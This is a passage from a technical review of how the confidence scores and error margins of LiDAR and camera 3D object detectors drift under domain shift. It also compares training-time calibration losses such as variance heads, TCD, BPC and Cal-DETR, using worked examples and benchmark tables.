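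How the calibration error varies with score depends on its cause. When objects become rarer, the ratio of correct to incorrect boxes falls by the same factor at every score. Halving this ratio lowers a precision of 0.95 only to 0.90 but lowers 0.5 to 0.33, so the largest errors are near the middle of the scale. When real objects receive lower scores, the detector can become overconfident at high scores and underconfident at low ones. Suppose 80 of 100 boxes near 0.8 are correct, as are 30 of 100 boxes near 0.3, and fog lowers the scores of 40 correct boxes from 0.8 to 0.3. Precision near 0.8 then falls to 40/60, or 0.67, while precision near 0.3 rises to 70/140, or 0.5.

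The average number of objects per scan varies widely between public datasets. *MDT3D* (Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2023) reports 6.3 cyclists per LiDAR scan in ONCE, a dataset from Chinese cities, and 0.3 in nuScenes. If only the number of cyclists differed, a score with a precision of 0.8 in ONCE would have a precision of 0.16 in nuScenes, but in practice the number of false boxes would differ too. Some of the variation comes from labelling. KITTI averages 3.8 cars per scan and Waymo 29.8, partly because KITTI's annotators labelled only the objects in view of the front camera.

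A detector can become less accurate without its calibration changing. If fog removed half of the correct boxes and half of the false ones at every score, the detector would miss many more objects, but its precision at each score would not change.

### Wider errors and constant offsets

Error margins can fail because the errors spread more widely or because they shift in one direction. Suppose a detector predicts a standard deviation of 0.3 metres for a car's position, and its errors on familiar data are normally distributed around zero with that deviation. The true position is then within 0.3 metres of the prediction in 68% of cases. If a new sensor doubles the errors, the same interval contains the true position in 38% of cases. If the spread stays the same but every box shifts 0.3 metres forward, the figure is 48%.

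Doubling the stated deviation fixes the first failure. For the constant offset, raising the stated deviation to 0.45 metres restores 68% coverage, but every box is still 0.3 metres too far forward. A tracker that averages nine frames and treats their errors as independent will then compute a standard deviation of 0.45/3, or 0.15 metres. Averaging reduces the random part of the error to 0.1 metres but leaves the 0.3-metre offset, so the tracker's interval of ±0.15 metres contains the true position only 7% of the time. Moving every box back by 0.3 metres would solve the problem without widening the interval, but this requires knowing the offset.

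### A different LiDAR

Researchers who isolate a single cause of shift usually measure accuracy but not calibration. Their experiments therefore don't show whether the detector's confidence scores change to match its accuracy.

In *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks*, Richter, Faion and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of changing only the LiDAR in real traffic. They drove 7,800 kilometres through 33 cities in six European countries with 64-line and 32-line LiDARs on the same roof, so both types recorded the same scenes at the same time. They trained a PIXOR-based detector on each sensor's data, starting from identical weights, and tested both versions on both sensors.

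The detector trained on 64-line lidar scans had a 25% higher average precision on 64-line scans than on 32-line scans. On the 32-line scans, the version trained on 32-line data did 6% better than the version trained on 64-line data. Most of the loss from switching to the coarser sensor therefore came from having fewer points on each object, and only a small part came from the mismatch with the training data.

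The mismatch had a clearer effect on how many points the detector needed. The version trained on 32-line scans needed an average of 70 points per object to find half of the objects in those scans, and the version trained on 64-line scans needed 98. An object with 80 points probably gets a lower score from the second version, which would change the ratio of correct to false boxes at each score. Richter and colleagues measured only accuracy, so this is an inference.

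The effect of the mismatch grows quickly as the sensors become less alike. Eskandar and colleagues also trained the detector PV-RCNN directly on the thinned KITTI scans. With 32 lines, this raised average precision for cars from 77.6 to 81.5, a relative gain of 5%, close to Richter's figure. With 16 lines, average precision rose from 54.1 to 72.7, a relative gain of 34%.

The scan pattern matters as well as the number of lines. Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR-CS Dataset*, simulated six LiDARs in identical scenes with identical labels. One of them, made by Livox, does not scan in horizontal lines. The table gives the mean average precision of the CenterPoint detector for three training sensors.

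| Trained on | Tested on 64 lines | 40 lines | 32 lines | 16 lines | Livox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 lines | 78.0 | 76.9 | 41.9 | 27.7 | 62.2 |
| 32 lines | 51.2 | 55.1 | 56.9 | 43.8 | 41.8 |
| 16 lines | 17.4 | 26.1 | 48.7 | 47.6 | 20.4 |

The detector trained on 64 lines lost almost nothing on the 40-line sensor, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the similar vertical angles of the beams. The detector trained on 16 lines fell from 47.6 to 17.4 on the 64-line sensor, although the 64-line scans contain more points. Eskandar's group found the opposite on KITTI, where every detector trained on 16 lines did better when tested on all 64. Extra points help only if their pattern resembles the training data. This probably explains the disagreement, because KITTI's 16 lines were a subset of the 64, while the simulated sensors send their beams at different angles.

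With any LiDAR, fewer points land on an object the farther away it is. The 64-line sensor in this simulation covers 26.9 degrees vertically, so its lines are about 0.43 degrees apart if they are evenly spaced. At 20 metres the gap between lines is 15 centimetres, and 12 lines hit a person 1.8 metres tall. At 60 metres only four do. The 32-line sensor spreads its lines over 40 degrees, so only one or two hit the person at 60 metres. *GACE* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 30% of the labelled pedestrians in the Waymo dataset have fewer than 20 points, and that such sparse objects lead to many false positives.

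They also found that SECOND's precision on Waymo vehicles varies with the vehicle's length and the side that faces the LiDAR. It is lower for vehicles 6 to 13 metres long, possibly because the training data contain few of them, and higher for vehicles seen from behind. Calibration can therefore fail when the mix of objects changes, even if the detector works as well as before on each kind. Suppose boxes with a score of 0.8 have a precision of 0.9 when they are near and 0.6 when they are far away. If two-thirds of them are near, the overall precision is 0.8, matching the score. On a motorway where two-thirds are far away, it is 0.7.

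Traffic and street width also affect point density. Soum-Fontez counted an average of 424 points per car in ONCE, which was recorded with a 40-line lidar, but 253 in KITTI, which was recorded with a 64-line lidar. ONCE's streets are narrow and crowded, so cars are generally closer to the sensor.

Mounting height also changes the scan. Fang and colleagues placed all their sensors at 2 metres, so their results do not cover this effect. A beam that points down at a fixed angle reaches the ground at a distance proportional to the sensor's height, so raising the sensor from 1.8 to 2.4 metres moves every ring of ground points outwards by a third. It also makes every object 0.6 metres lower relative to the sensor. If the engineers do not correct for this, a detector that has learned typical heights relative to the sensor may place its boxes too high. Wider margins would be a poor remedy because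 the error is a constant offset.

### Cars of a different size

Cars are smaller in Germany, where KITTI was recorded, than in the United States, where Waymo was recorded. The average labelled car measures 3.9 × 1.6 × 1.5 metres in KITTI and 4.6 × 2.1 × 1.7 metres in Waymo. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, trained the LiDAR detector PointRCNN on five datasets and tested each version on the other four. On Waymo cars of moderate difficulty, the version trained on Waymo had an average precision of 67.9 and the version trained on KITTI had 12.3. When the researchers gave each detected box the true size of its car, without changing the box's position or heading, the KITTI version's average precision rose to 63.0.

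The detector found most of the American cars but drew boxes of the wrong size around them. Wang and colleagues saw the same problem when they tested a Waymo-trained version on KITTI. Its boxes stayed close to the size of American cars, although the German cars in KITTI were smaller.

The matching rule determines whether this counts as a calibration failure. A box of KITTI's average size, centred perfectly on a car of Waymo's average size, has an overlap (IoU) of 9.4/16.4, or 0.57. It fails the usual IoU threshold of 0.7 but passes any rule based on centre distance. If the detector keeps giving such boxes a score of 0.9, it is badly overconfident under the IoU rule but may be well calibrated under a centre-distance rule. Wang's group measured accuracy, not calibration, so the size of this effect on real scores is unknown.

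The size margins would fail under either rule. If a detector's predicted lengths were 0.7 metres too short on average, and the actual and predicted standard deviations were both 0.3 metres, its 68% intervals would contain the true length only 9% of the time.

An error in a car's length also affects its estimated position, because LiDAR measures mainly the near side of the car. Feng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the errors in length and in forward position for cars directly ahead. In their examples, the detector located the near end well and the far end poorly. If a box's near end is correct but the box is 0.7 metres too short, its centre is 0.35 metres too close to the sensor.

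Wang and colleagues tried adding the average size difference to every predicted box, but this did not reliably remove the offset. For the KITTI-trained detector, it raised average precision only from 12.3 to 13.1 on Waymo and lowered it from 22.3 to 7.9 on Argoverse, a dataset from Miami and Pittsburgh. Their explanation is that the predicted sizes had already moved slightly towards those of the new cars, so adding the full difference was too much.

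### Snow, fog and rain

Snowflakes and fog droplets scatter laser light. Some of it returns to the sensor and creates points where there is no object, while pulses aimed at real objects return weakly or not at all. The missing points tend to lower the scores of real objects, and the extra points can produce false boxes. Both effects reduce the ratio of correct to false boxes at high scores.

Eskandar and colleagues conclude that detection in bad weather is hard in itself, and that training on bad-weather data does little to help. They trained each of nine detectors twice, once on clear-weather Waymo data and once on recordings from rainy Kirkland, and tested both versions in Kirkland. The clear-weather versions did as well or better, especially on pedestrians, which suggests that the detectors' errors in rain don't come from unfamiliarity with it.

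However, the comparison is not entirely fair, because Kirkland has about 21,000 labelled pedestrians for training and even the fifth of Waymo that they used should contain about 20 times as many. The initial weather experiments by Richter and colleagues showed separate losses from having fewer points and from the mismatch with the training data.

In principle, losing information harms calibration less than a mismatch between training and test data does. A detector trained on plenty of rain could learn that sparse, noisy objects are often false and give them lower scores, even if it could not detect them any better. Neither study tested this.

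### Cameras, focal length and brightness

A camera does not measure distance directly. An object of height H at distance Z appears in the image with a height of

$$h=\frac{fH}{Z}$$

where f is the focal length in pixels. A network that has learned to estimate distance from apparent size has also learned the focal length of its training camera. With another lens, its estimates are wrong by the ratio of the two focal lengths.

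*Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) gives the focal length as a multiple of half the image height: 3.82 for KITTI and 2.82 for nuScenes, a ratio of 1.35. In images scaled to the same height, a car 30 metres from the nuScenes camera looks as small as one 41 metres from the KITTI camera. Without a correction for the lens, a detector trained on KITTI would place the nuScenes car about 11 metres too far away. At 10 metres, the error would be 3.5 metres. Because the error grows in proportion to distance, shifting every prediction or widening every margin by the same amount cannot correct it. Under a 2-metre matching rule, every detection of a car more than about 6 metres away would count as a false positive, whatever its confidence score.

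Across tests, focal length affects accuracy most. *Towards Intrinsic-Aware Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that moving the image centre by 200 pixels on KITTI reduced accuracy only slightly, while an equivalent change in focal length reduced it much more. Like the other studies of a single cause, it measured accuracy, not calibration.

Networks also estimate distance from how high an object appears in the image, since points on the road closer to the horizon are farther away. On flat ground, the distance to a point at a given place in the image is proportional to the camera's height. If engineers raise a camera from 1.5 to 1.8 metres above the road, an object at the same place in the image is 20% farther away than the learned relation implies. *MonoEdge* (2023) describes directly predicted depth as generally overfitted to the lens and mounting of the training camera.

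PETR, the camera detector in Beemelmanns's benchmark, takes the geometry of its cameras as part of its input. This should make it less dependent on a particular lens, but some dependence may remain if all the training cameras are similar.

Glare and darkness remove the edges and textures that a network uses to recognise an object in a camera image and judge its distance. But a LiDAR supplies its own light, so Soum-Fontez and colleagues consider the difference between day and night negligible for it.

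### Confidence far from the training data

Common network designs do not guarantee that confidence falls as the input becomes less like the training data. Most networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. A straight line leading away from the training data eventually enters a region it never leaves, where the logit usually rises or falls steadily without limit.

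Suppose the logit in the last region is 0.5x − 1, where x is a measured feature, and the training data end at x = 6. At that point the logit is 2 and the score is 0.88. At x = 20, far outside the training data, the logit is 9 and the score is 0.9999. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that confidence almost always grows like this in classifiers of this type. If the logit falls instead, a detector may become extremely confident that there is no object.

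The argument also applies to error margins. Beemelmanns's detectors predict the logarithm of the variance, so if that output also changes linearly, the predicted variance either shrinks towards zero or grows without limit, largely regardless of the actual error.

The theorem has limited relevance to driving. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that real inputs are bounded, so confidence cannot become arbitrarily high. A pixel cannot be brighter than white, and a LiDAR detector ignores points beyond the edge of its grid. Snow also does not simply multiply every input value by a constant. The theorem shows that nothing in the design forces confidence down on strange inputs, but how confident a detector will be in snow has to be measured.

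### Measured calibration errors

Beemelmanns and colleagues measured the calibration of two uncorrected detectors on clean nuScenes data and under MultiCorrupt's simulated corruptions. The table gives the average over all corruptions and severities, in percent.

| Measure | PETR (camera), clean | PETR, corrupted | SECOND (LiDAR), clean | SECOND, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-ECE | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
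| LaECE | 27.2 | 29.1 | 17.4 | 21.6 |
| MCA, centre | 4.4 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| MCA, size | 4.6 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| MCA, heading | 11.4 | 12.5 | 14.6 | 16.3 |

All ten measures became worse under corruption. D-ECE rose by about half in both detectors, so about two-thirds of the calibration error measured under corruption was already present on clean data.

The increase in D-ECE can also understate how much precision has changed. If boxes with a score of 0.8 have a precision of 0.9 on familiar data, halving the ratio of correct to false boxes lowers the precision to 0.82. The scores then look better calibrated than before, although a larger share of the boxes is false. On KITTI, Feng's detector was underconfident for scores above 0.7 and overconfident below, so a shift that lowers precision could reduce its calibration error in the upper range and increase it in the lower one.

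The LiDAR detector's error margins were least accurate when the simulation misaligned the LiDAR. The MCA for the centre rose from 4.7% to 8.2%, compared with 6.8% with fewer beams, 6.4% in fog and 5.9% in snow. This fits the argument about offsets, because a LiDAR one degree out of line misplaces every object 50 metres away by 0.87 metres in the same direction. The scan itself contains nothing unusual that would cause the detector to widen its margins.

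For the camera detector, MCA was highest in snow (6.0%) and excess brightness (5.6%). In darkness it was 4.2%, slightly lower than on clean images. MCA leaves out missed objects, so the lower figure does not mean that the detector worked well in the dark.

Feng and colleagues measured how calibration changed between two real datasets. They added a variance head to PIXOR, trained the detector on KITTI, and averaged the calibration error over its class score and six box outputs. The mean error was 0.159 on KITTI and 0.218 on nuScenes, an increase of 37%. The result shows that real shifts can worsen calibration, not just simulated ones, but it doesn't show whether the LiDAR, the cities or the weather was responsible, because all three changed at once.

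Beemelmanns and colleagues also tested a change of city with the same type of LiDAR and cameras. A PETR detector trained in Boston had a D-ECE of 10.1% in Singapore, and an MCA of 10.1% for the centre and 11.8% for size. They give no figures for the same detector in Boston, so the effect of the move is uncertain. The detector trained on both cities had an MCA of 4.4% and 4.6% on its clean test scenes, but it also had more training data. The gap still casts doubt on their suggestion that box geometry changes little between cities.

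*Calib3D* (2024) found similar failures in networks that assign a class to every LiDAR point. Their calibration errors were extremely high in fog, under motion blur, on a different sensor and under crosstalk, where a LiDAR picks up another LiDAR's pulses. These networks don't predict boxes or error margins, so the results are relevant only to detectors' class scores.

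## Training a detector to report its own uncertainty

Engineers can respond to these failures by changing how the detector learns. Training adjusts a network to minimise a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Training-time calibration adds outputs that estimate the detector's error, or adds loss terms that penalise badly calibrated scores.

The best argument for this approach is that uncertainty differs from object to object. One car 40 metres away may be in full view while another at the same distance is half hidden behind a van. If the detector gives both the same error margin, multiplying every margin by one factor after training leaves them equal. A detector that learns to estimate its own errors can use anything in the sensor data that predicts them. It estimates them in the same pass that produces the boxes, while an ensemble of six networks needs six passes. It needs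 no labelled data beyond the training set, and the extra training signal may make the boxes more accurate.

Beemelmanns and colleagues provide some evidence for the first point by comparing a variance head with a simple rule that predicts an object's variance from its distance, fitted separately for each class. On clean data, the rule beat the camera detector's variance head, with an MCA for the centre of 2.4% against 4.4%. Under simulated corruptions, the rule's MCA rose to 7.4%, while the head's rose only to 5.1%. The rule predicts the same variance for a car in snow as for a car at the same distance in sunshine, whereas the head also receives information from the camera image.

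### How a variance head learns

For each coordinate of the centre, the network outputs an estimate x̂ and a second number u, the logarithm of the variance σ². Using the logarithm lets u take any value while the variance, e^u, stays positive. If the labelled coordinate is x, the loss is

$$L=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\hat{x}-x)^2e^{-u}+u\right]$$

This is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution without its constant.

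The network can learn to predict variance without variance labels, because the position labels are enough to compute the error. Suppose the network predicts the same standard deviation for a group of boxes with similar inputs, and half of its position predictions are off by 0.1 metres and half by 0.5 metres. The mean squared error is 0.13 square metres. The average loss is 4.20 if the predicted standard deviation is 0.1 metres, and 0.07 if it is 1 metre. The loss is lowest, at −0.52, when the predicted standard deviation is 0.36 metres, the square root of the mean squared error. Training therefore moves the predicted variance towards the mean squared error of boxes with similar inputs.

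*A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) derives a similar result for networks that reconstruct scenes from images. These networks also learn confidence without labels for it, and at the optimum, confidence is inversely proportional to the mean error of the training points given that confidence. The paper adds that this mean depends on which data it is taken over. A detector's uncertainty head trained in clear weather therefore predicts the errors that similar-looking boxes had in clear weather. It has no direct way to represent what the network has not learned. A related design, called evidential outputs, is intended to do this.

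The loss also changes how the network learns positions. The size of each box's gradient with respect to the position estimate x̂ is its error divided by σ². For the same error, a box with a predicted standard deviation of 1 metre therefore has a gradient 25 times smaller than one with 0.2 metres. This can improve accuracy by reducing the influence of objects that can't be located well, such as a car with three LiDAR points. It can also harm accuracy if the network predicts large variances for difficult objects and then learns little from them.

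The same loss applies to length, width and height. The detectors in the nuScenes benchmark predict the logarithm of each dimension, but Beemelmanns and colleagues convert it back to metres before computing the error, so the variance is in square metres.

Heading needs a different distribution because angles wrap around. Headings of 359 and 1 degrees differ by 2 degrees, but a normal distribution would treat them as 358 degrees apart. The von Mises distribution is the usual counterpart of the normal distribution on a circle. Its concentration κ is roughly 1/σ² when errors are small, so a typical error of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) corresponds to a κ of 100. Its negative log-likelihood, again without the constant, is

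$$L_\theta=\log I_0(\kappa)-\kappa\cos(\hat{\theta}-\theta)$$

where I₀ is a standard function (a modified Bessel function) that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The first term grows with κ, which penalises a high stated precision, and the second rewards that precision when the heading is right. Beemelmanns and colleagues print the second term as +κ[1 − cos(θ̂ − θ)]. That version of the loss is lowest at κ = 0 whatever the error, so it is probably a misprint. They also add a penalty that discourages very small concentrations and keeps training stable.

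Heading was the worst-calibrated output of both their detectors, possibly in part because the von Mises distribution has only one peak. Suppose a detector estimates the heading of 90% of cars perfectly and mistakes the front for the back in the other 10%. If it cannot tell which cars it has reversed, the best κ is 2.9, a spread of about 34 degrees, even though every error is either 0 or 180 degrees.

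### The energy score

The energy score is a proper scoring rule that is less sensitive to outliers than the Gaussian loss. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the predicted distribution, it is

$$\mathrm{ES}=\mathbb{E}\,|X-x|-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|X-X'|$$

The first term of the energy score is the average distance from draws of the predicted distribution to the true value. The second term subtracts half the average distance between the draws, so it lowers the score only slightly when the distribution is too narrow. For a predicted standard deviation of 0.2 metres, doubling the error from 1 to 2 metres raises the squared term of the Gaussian loss from 12.5 to 50, but raises the energy score only from 0.9 to 1.9. A few badly misplaced boxes therefore affect the predicted variances less than they would under the Gaussian loss.

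Beemelmanns and colleagues trained both detectors with each loss. The table shows the MCA in percent on clean data, then its average under simulated corruptions. "Likelihood" refers to the Gaussian and von Mises losses.

| Box output | PETR, likelihood | PETR, energy score | SECOND, likelihood | SECOND, energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 4.4 → 5.1 | 6.9 → 8.2 | 4.7 → 6.4 | 3.4 → 6.1 |
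| Size | 4.6 → 6.2 | 7.1 → 6.7 | 4.6 → 6.3 | 6.2 → 6.2 |
| Heading | 11.4 → 12.5 | 11.5 → 12.7 | 14.6 → 16.3 | 8.1 → 15.1 |

The likelihood losses were better than the energy score for every output of the camera detector. For the LiDAR detector, the energy score gave much better heading margins on clean data, but corruption removed most of that advantage. Mean average precision was the same with either loss, so the choice affected only the margins. Neither loss is clearly better overall, and there is no sign in these results that resistance to outliers in training carries over to corrupted data.

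### Early results on KITTI

Feng and colleagues tested in 2019 whether a further loss term could improve a variance head. They trained PIXOR for 45 epochs (passes through the training data) with an ordinary squared error, then for 100 more with the Gaussian loss. Because that loss has no direct target for the variance, they considered it no guarantee of calibration. They therefore added a term that compares each stated variance with the squared error of the same box:

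$$L_{\text{calib}}=\bigl\|\boldsymbol{\sigma}^2-(\mathbf{y}-\hat{\mathbf{y}})^2\bigr\|$$

The mean calibration error on KITTI fell from 0.159 to 0.115. The error for width halved from 0.286 to 0.142, but the error for the class score, which the new term does not directly affect, fell only from 0.109 to 0.101.

As written, the term is also biased, because its unsquared distance pulls the predicted variance towards the median squared error rather than the mean. For a single output with normally distributed errors, the median is only 0.45 times the mean, so this term alone would make the predicted standard deviation about a third too small. The Gaussian loss counteracts this bias to a degree that depends on the relative weights of the two terms.

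Adding the new term to the detector with a variance head raised average precision by 3.4 to 3.7 points, depending on how difficult the cars were to detect. Feng and colleagues suggest that the term restrains the variances and so helps the network learn positions. On cars of moderate difficulty, the variance head alone lowered average precision from the original PIXOR's 80.8 to 78.3, while the variance head and the new term together raised it to 81.8. These results therefore support the claim that learning uncertainty improves accuracy only when the new term is included, and only for one class on one dataset.

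As training continued, the position error on held-out data kept falling, but the calibration error tended to rise after epoch 65. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A network that has partly memorised its training examples makes smaller errors on them than on new data, and the variance head learns to predict those smaller errors. If the typical error is 0.2 metres on the training set and 0.3 metres on new data, an interval meant to contain 68% of true values contains 50%. Engineers who stop training when accuracy peaks may therefore train past the point of best calibration.

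Separate variances also don't capture correlations between box errors, such as the correlation of 0.62 between errors in length and forward position. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 metres for the centre and 0.4 metres for the length. If the two errors were independent, each end of the car would have a standard deviation of 0.28 metres. With the observed correlation, the standard deviation is 0.17 metres at the near end and 0.36 metres at the far end. Assuming independence therefore greatly overstates the uncertainty of the near end, which is the end a following car must not hit. A head could predict the full covariance matrix, but for seven box parameters this takes 28 numbers instead of 7. Feng and colleagues also suggest describing the box by different parameters whose errors are independent.

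### Losses for confidence scores

A variance head does not calibrate the confidence score. Four methods for ordinary 2D detectors try to do this during training. All four share an author, Muhammad Haris Khan, and the gains below come from the developers' own reports.

Munir, Khan and colleagues, in *Towards Improving Calibration in Object Detection Under Domain Shift* (2022), proposed a loss called TCD, for train-time calibration for detection. It is the average of two terms:

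$$d_{\text{cls}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl|\bar{s}_k-\bar{q}_k\bigr|,\qquad d_{\text{det}}=\operatorname{mean}\bigl|\mathrm{IoU}-s\bigr|$$

In the first term, s̄ₖ is the average score for class k over all positions in a small batch of images, and q̄ₖ is the share of positions that belong to that class. This term is weak on its own because scores of 0.9 for empty road and 0.1 for a car have the same average, 0.5, as the correct answers, 0 and 1. The second term covers only positions that contain an object, and compares the score with how much the predicted box overlaps the label. A box with a score of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.7 contributes 0.25.

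For FCOS, a one-stage detector trained on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, TCD lowered D-ECE from 15.1% to 9.4%. When Munir and colleagues added simulated fog to the test images, TCD lowered D-ECE from 18.4% to 5.5% and raised average precision from 20.4 to 22.4. Without the overlap term, D-ECE was 13.3% on clear images and 8.1% in fog, so that term accounted for most of the improvement on clear images but only about a fifth of it in fog.

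Munir and colleagues also worked on detectors that adapt to a new setting by training on unlabelled images from it. Such a detector treats its own confident detections as labels, so a confident mistake becomes a training target of 1. The researchers ran the detector several times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and lowered the target when the scores and boxes varied between runs. For a detector adapting from clear to foggy images, this reduced D-ECE from 22.1% to 19.5%, and adding TCD reduced it further to 16.7%.

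The next loss, BPC, addresses the fact that training targets for scores are exactly 0 or 1, which Munir, Khan and colleagues, in *Bridging Precision and Confidence*, regard as an important cause of overconfidence. BPC sorts the boxes in a batch into four groups by whether they are correct and whether their score reaches 0.5. Let G be the number of boxes with a fitting score (correct and high, or wrong and low) and B the number of the rest. The loss is

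$$L_{\text{BPC}}=\log\left(1+\frac{B}{G}\right)$$

With seven fitting boxes (G) and three others (B), the loss is 0.36. Counts change in jumps and so provide no useful gradient for training, so BPC replaces them with smooth sums. For example, a correct box with a high score s adds s·tanh(s) to G, and a wrong box with a high score adds (1 − s)·tanh(s) to B.

Minimising BPC alone would not calibrate a detector. If a network gives the same score s, above 0.5, to a group of boxes it cannot tell apart, and 70% of them are correct, the ratio B/G is 0.3(1 − s)/(0.7s). This falls to 0 as s approaches 1, so the loss is lower at a score of 1 than at 0.7. BPC may still help because Deformable DETR, the transformer detector in these tests, also trains with the focal loss, which gives little weight to easy examples and biases scores in the opposite direction. With the usual exponent of 2 and equal weights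 for objects and background, the focal loss is lowest at a score of about 0.63 for boxes that are correct 80% of the time. The two biases can partly cancel, but the right balance may differ for another detector.

Pathiraja, Gunawardhana and Khan (2023), in *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection*, use dropout to compute the training loss. Their method, MCCL, runs the last layers several times with dropout, computes the mean and variance of each output, and converts a variance v into a certainty, 1 − tanh(v). One loss term compares the average of confidence and certainty for each class with how often the class occurs. Another compares the certainty of each predicted box with how much the box overlaps the label. The class term penalizes a network that consistently and correctly rules out a class, because its confidence of 0 and certainty of 1 average to 0.5,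 while the target is 0.

MCCL lowered the calibration error of FCOS from 9.4% to 7.6% on Cityscapes and from 11.2% to 9.0% in simulated fog. The error of Deformable DETR stayed at 9.7% on Cityscapes and fell only from 9.5% to 9.4% in fog. Pathiraja and colleagues used the version of D-ECE that also sorts boxes by position and size, so these figures are not comparable with those for the other methods.

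*Cal-DETR* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2023) applies only to transformer detectors, in which every decoder layer can produce its own class logits. It measures uncertainty as the variance v of a logit across the layers and multiplies the final logit by 1 − tanh(v). With a variance of 0.5, a logit of 2 shrinks to 1.08, which lowers the score from 0.88 to 0.75. The same operation raises low scores, so with that variance the score for a logit of −4 rises from 0.02 to 0.10.

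The method also mixes logits during training. For each query that has an object, it replaces the logits with 90% of their own value plus 10% of the average over all such queries in the batch, and it softens the class labels to match. An extra loss on these mixtures gives the network some targets other than 0 and 1. On COCO, scaling the logits alone lowered D-ECE from 12.8% to 11.0%, mixing alone lowered it to 9.5%, and both together lowered it to 8.4%.

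Three of the methods have results for the same Deformable DETR detector. The table gives D-ECE in percent. BDD100K is another collection of driving images, and Sim10k contains video game images.

| Trained on | Tested on | Untreated | TCD | BPC | Cal-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | COCO | 12.8 | 11.8 | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| COCO | COCO, corrupted | 10.8 | 10.4 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| Cityscapes | Cityscapes | 13.8 | 11.9 | 9.9 | 8.4 |
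| Cityscapes | Cityscapes, simulated fog | 19.5 | 14.3 | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Cityscapes | BDD100K | 11.7 | 12.8 | 10.6 | 11.4 |
| Sim10k | Sim10k | 10.3 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Sim10k | BDD100K, cars only | 7.3 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The training losses reduced calibration error in all but one case, and average precision stayed about the same or rose slightly in most tests. The gains were large in simulated fog but small on BDD100K, a different dataset from the one used for training. In a separate test, repeating BPC training with three random starting points gave errors from 8.6% to 9.1%, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point mean little. TCD did better on BDD100K with other detectors, lowering the error of FCOS from 19.5% to 12.4%, so the effect of a loss depends on the detector. Kuzucu and colleagues found that carefully fitted post-hoc corrections can beat these methods.

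### Tests on 3D detectors

In *Calibrating the Full Predictive Class Distribution of 3D Object Detectors*, Schröder, Schlüter and Lienkamp (2025) argue for calibrating the probabilities of all classes, not just the most likely one. A detector might give an object a probability of 0.6 of being a pedestrian and 0.3 of being a cyclist. D-ECE checks only the 0.6, but a planner estimating how fast the object could move also needs an accurate probability that it is a cyclist.

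One study proposed two loss terms for training 3D detectors, one that calibrates only the dominant class prediction and one that calibrates the probabilities of all classes. It also derived a metric that covers both the dominant class and the secondary ones. For the LiDAR detectors CenterPoint and PillarNet, combining the all-class loss with isotonic regression, a correction fitted after training, gave the best calibration of both dominant and secondary classes. For a third detector, DSVT-Pillar, no single method calibrated both.

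The strongest evidence against the 2D methods comes from Beemelmanns and colleagues, who applied two of them, TCD and Cal-DETR, to their two detectors on the nuScenes benchmark. All figures are percentages from clean data.

| Method | PETR, D-ECE | PETR, LaECE | PETR, mAP | SECOND, D-ECE | SECOND, LaECE | SECOND, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 8.6 | 27.2 | 38.3 | 15.5 | 17.4 | 54.5 |
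| TCD | 9.6 | 24.5 | 38.3 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 54.4 |
| Cal-DETR | 9.3 | 30.1 | 37.1 | 15.5 | 19.9 | 53.6 |

The only clear improvement is TCD's lower LaECE for the camera detector. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute TCD's poor results to its use of overlap, which falls faster in three dimensions than in two. Shifting a box by a fifth of its size along every axis leaves an IoU of 0.47 in an image but 0.34 in 3D. The difference is larger for errors in distance, since placing a pedestrian one metre too far away hardly changes the box in the image but leaves the 3D box with no overlap with the label.

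When a predicted box doesn't overlap the true box, TCD sets a target of 0 for its score, even if the benchmark counts the detection as correct because it is within 2 metres. The ordinary classification loss pulls the same score towards 1. Because TCD uses the absolute difference between score and overlap, it pulls the score down just as strongly for a pedestrian with no overlap as for a car whose overlap is slightly below its score. Small objects therefore receive contradictory training signals, and nuScenes has many of them, including traffic cones.

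This may also explain why TCD improved LaECE but worsened D-ECE. The camera detector places many boxes poorly. Lowering their scores brings them closer to the placement quality that LaECE uses but can take them further from the precision that D-ECE uses. BPC and MCCL also rely on overlap, so they would probably have the same problem.

A loss could use centre distance instead of overlap, as the benchmark's metrics do. Beemelmanns and colleagues kept overlap in their version of TCD, so the result is stronger evidence against a loss designed for images than against training-time calibration in general.

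Cal-DETR has a different weakness. Beemelmanns and colleagues point out that its designers did not plan for the large class imbalance in nuScenes. The average used for mixing comes mostly from common objects such as cars, so it has little relevance to rare classes. Munir and colleagues had themselves warned that Cal-DETR could struggle with rare classes and that TCD might improve them less. Poor tuning does not seem to explain the result, because Beemelmanns and colleagues tried three mixing weights and chose 0.8, which gave lower errors than the original 0.9.

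Variation between decoder layers was an even worse estimate of box error. When Beemelmanns and colleagues used the variance of the boxes across six layers as the error margin, the MCA for the centre was 32% for the camera detector and 34% for the LiDAR detector, against less than 5% for the variance heads. An interval of zero width would score 50%. Each layer refines the previous layer's estimate, so the boxes can be close together but in the wrong position.

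Beemelmanns and colleagues did not test TCD or Cal-DETR under corruption or under the shift from Boston to Singapore, so their benchmark does not show whether the large gains for 2D detectors in fog carry over to 3D. The results on clean data give little reason to expect similar gains unless the losses are changed.

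## Correcting scores and variances after training

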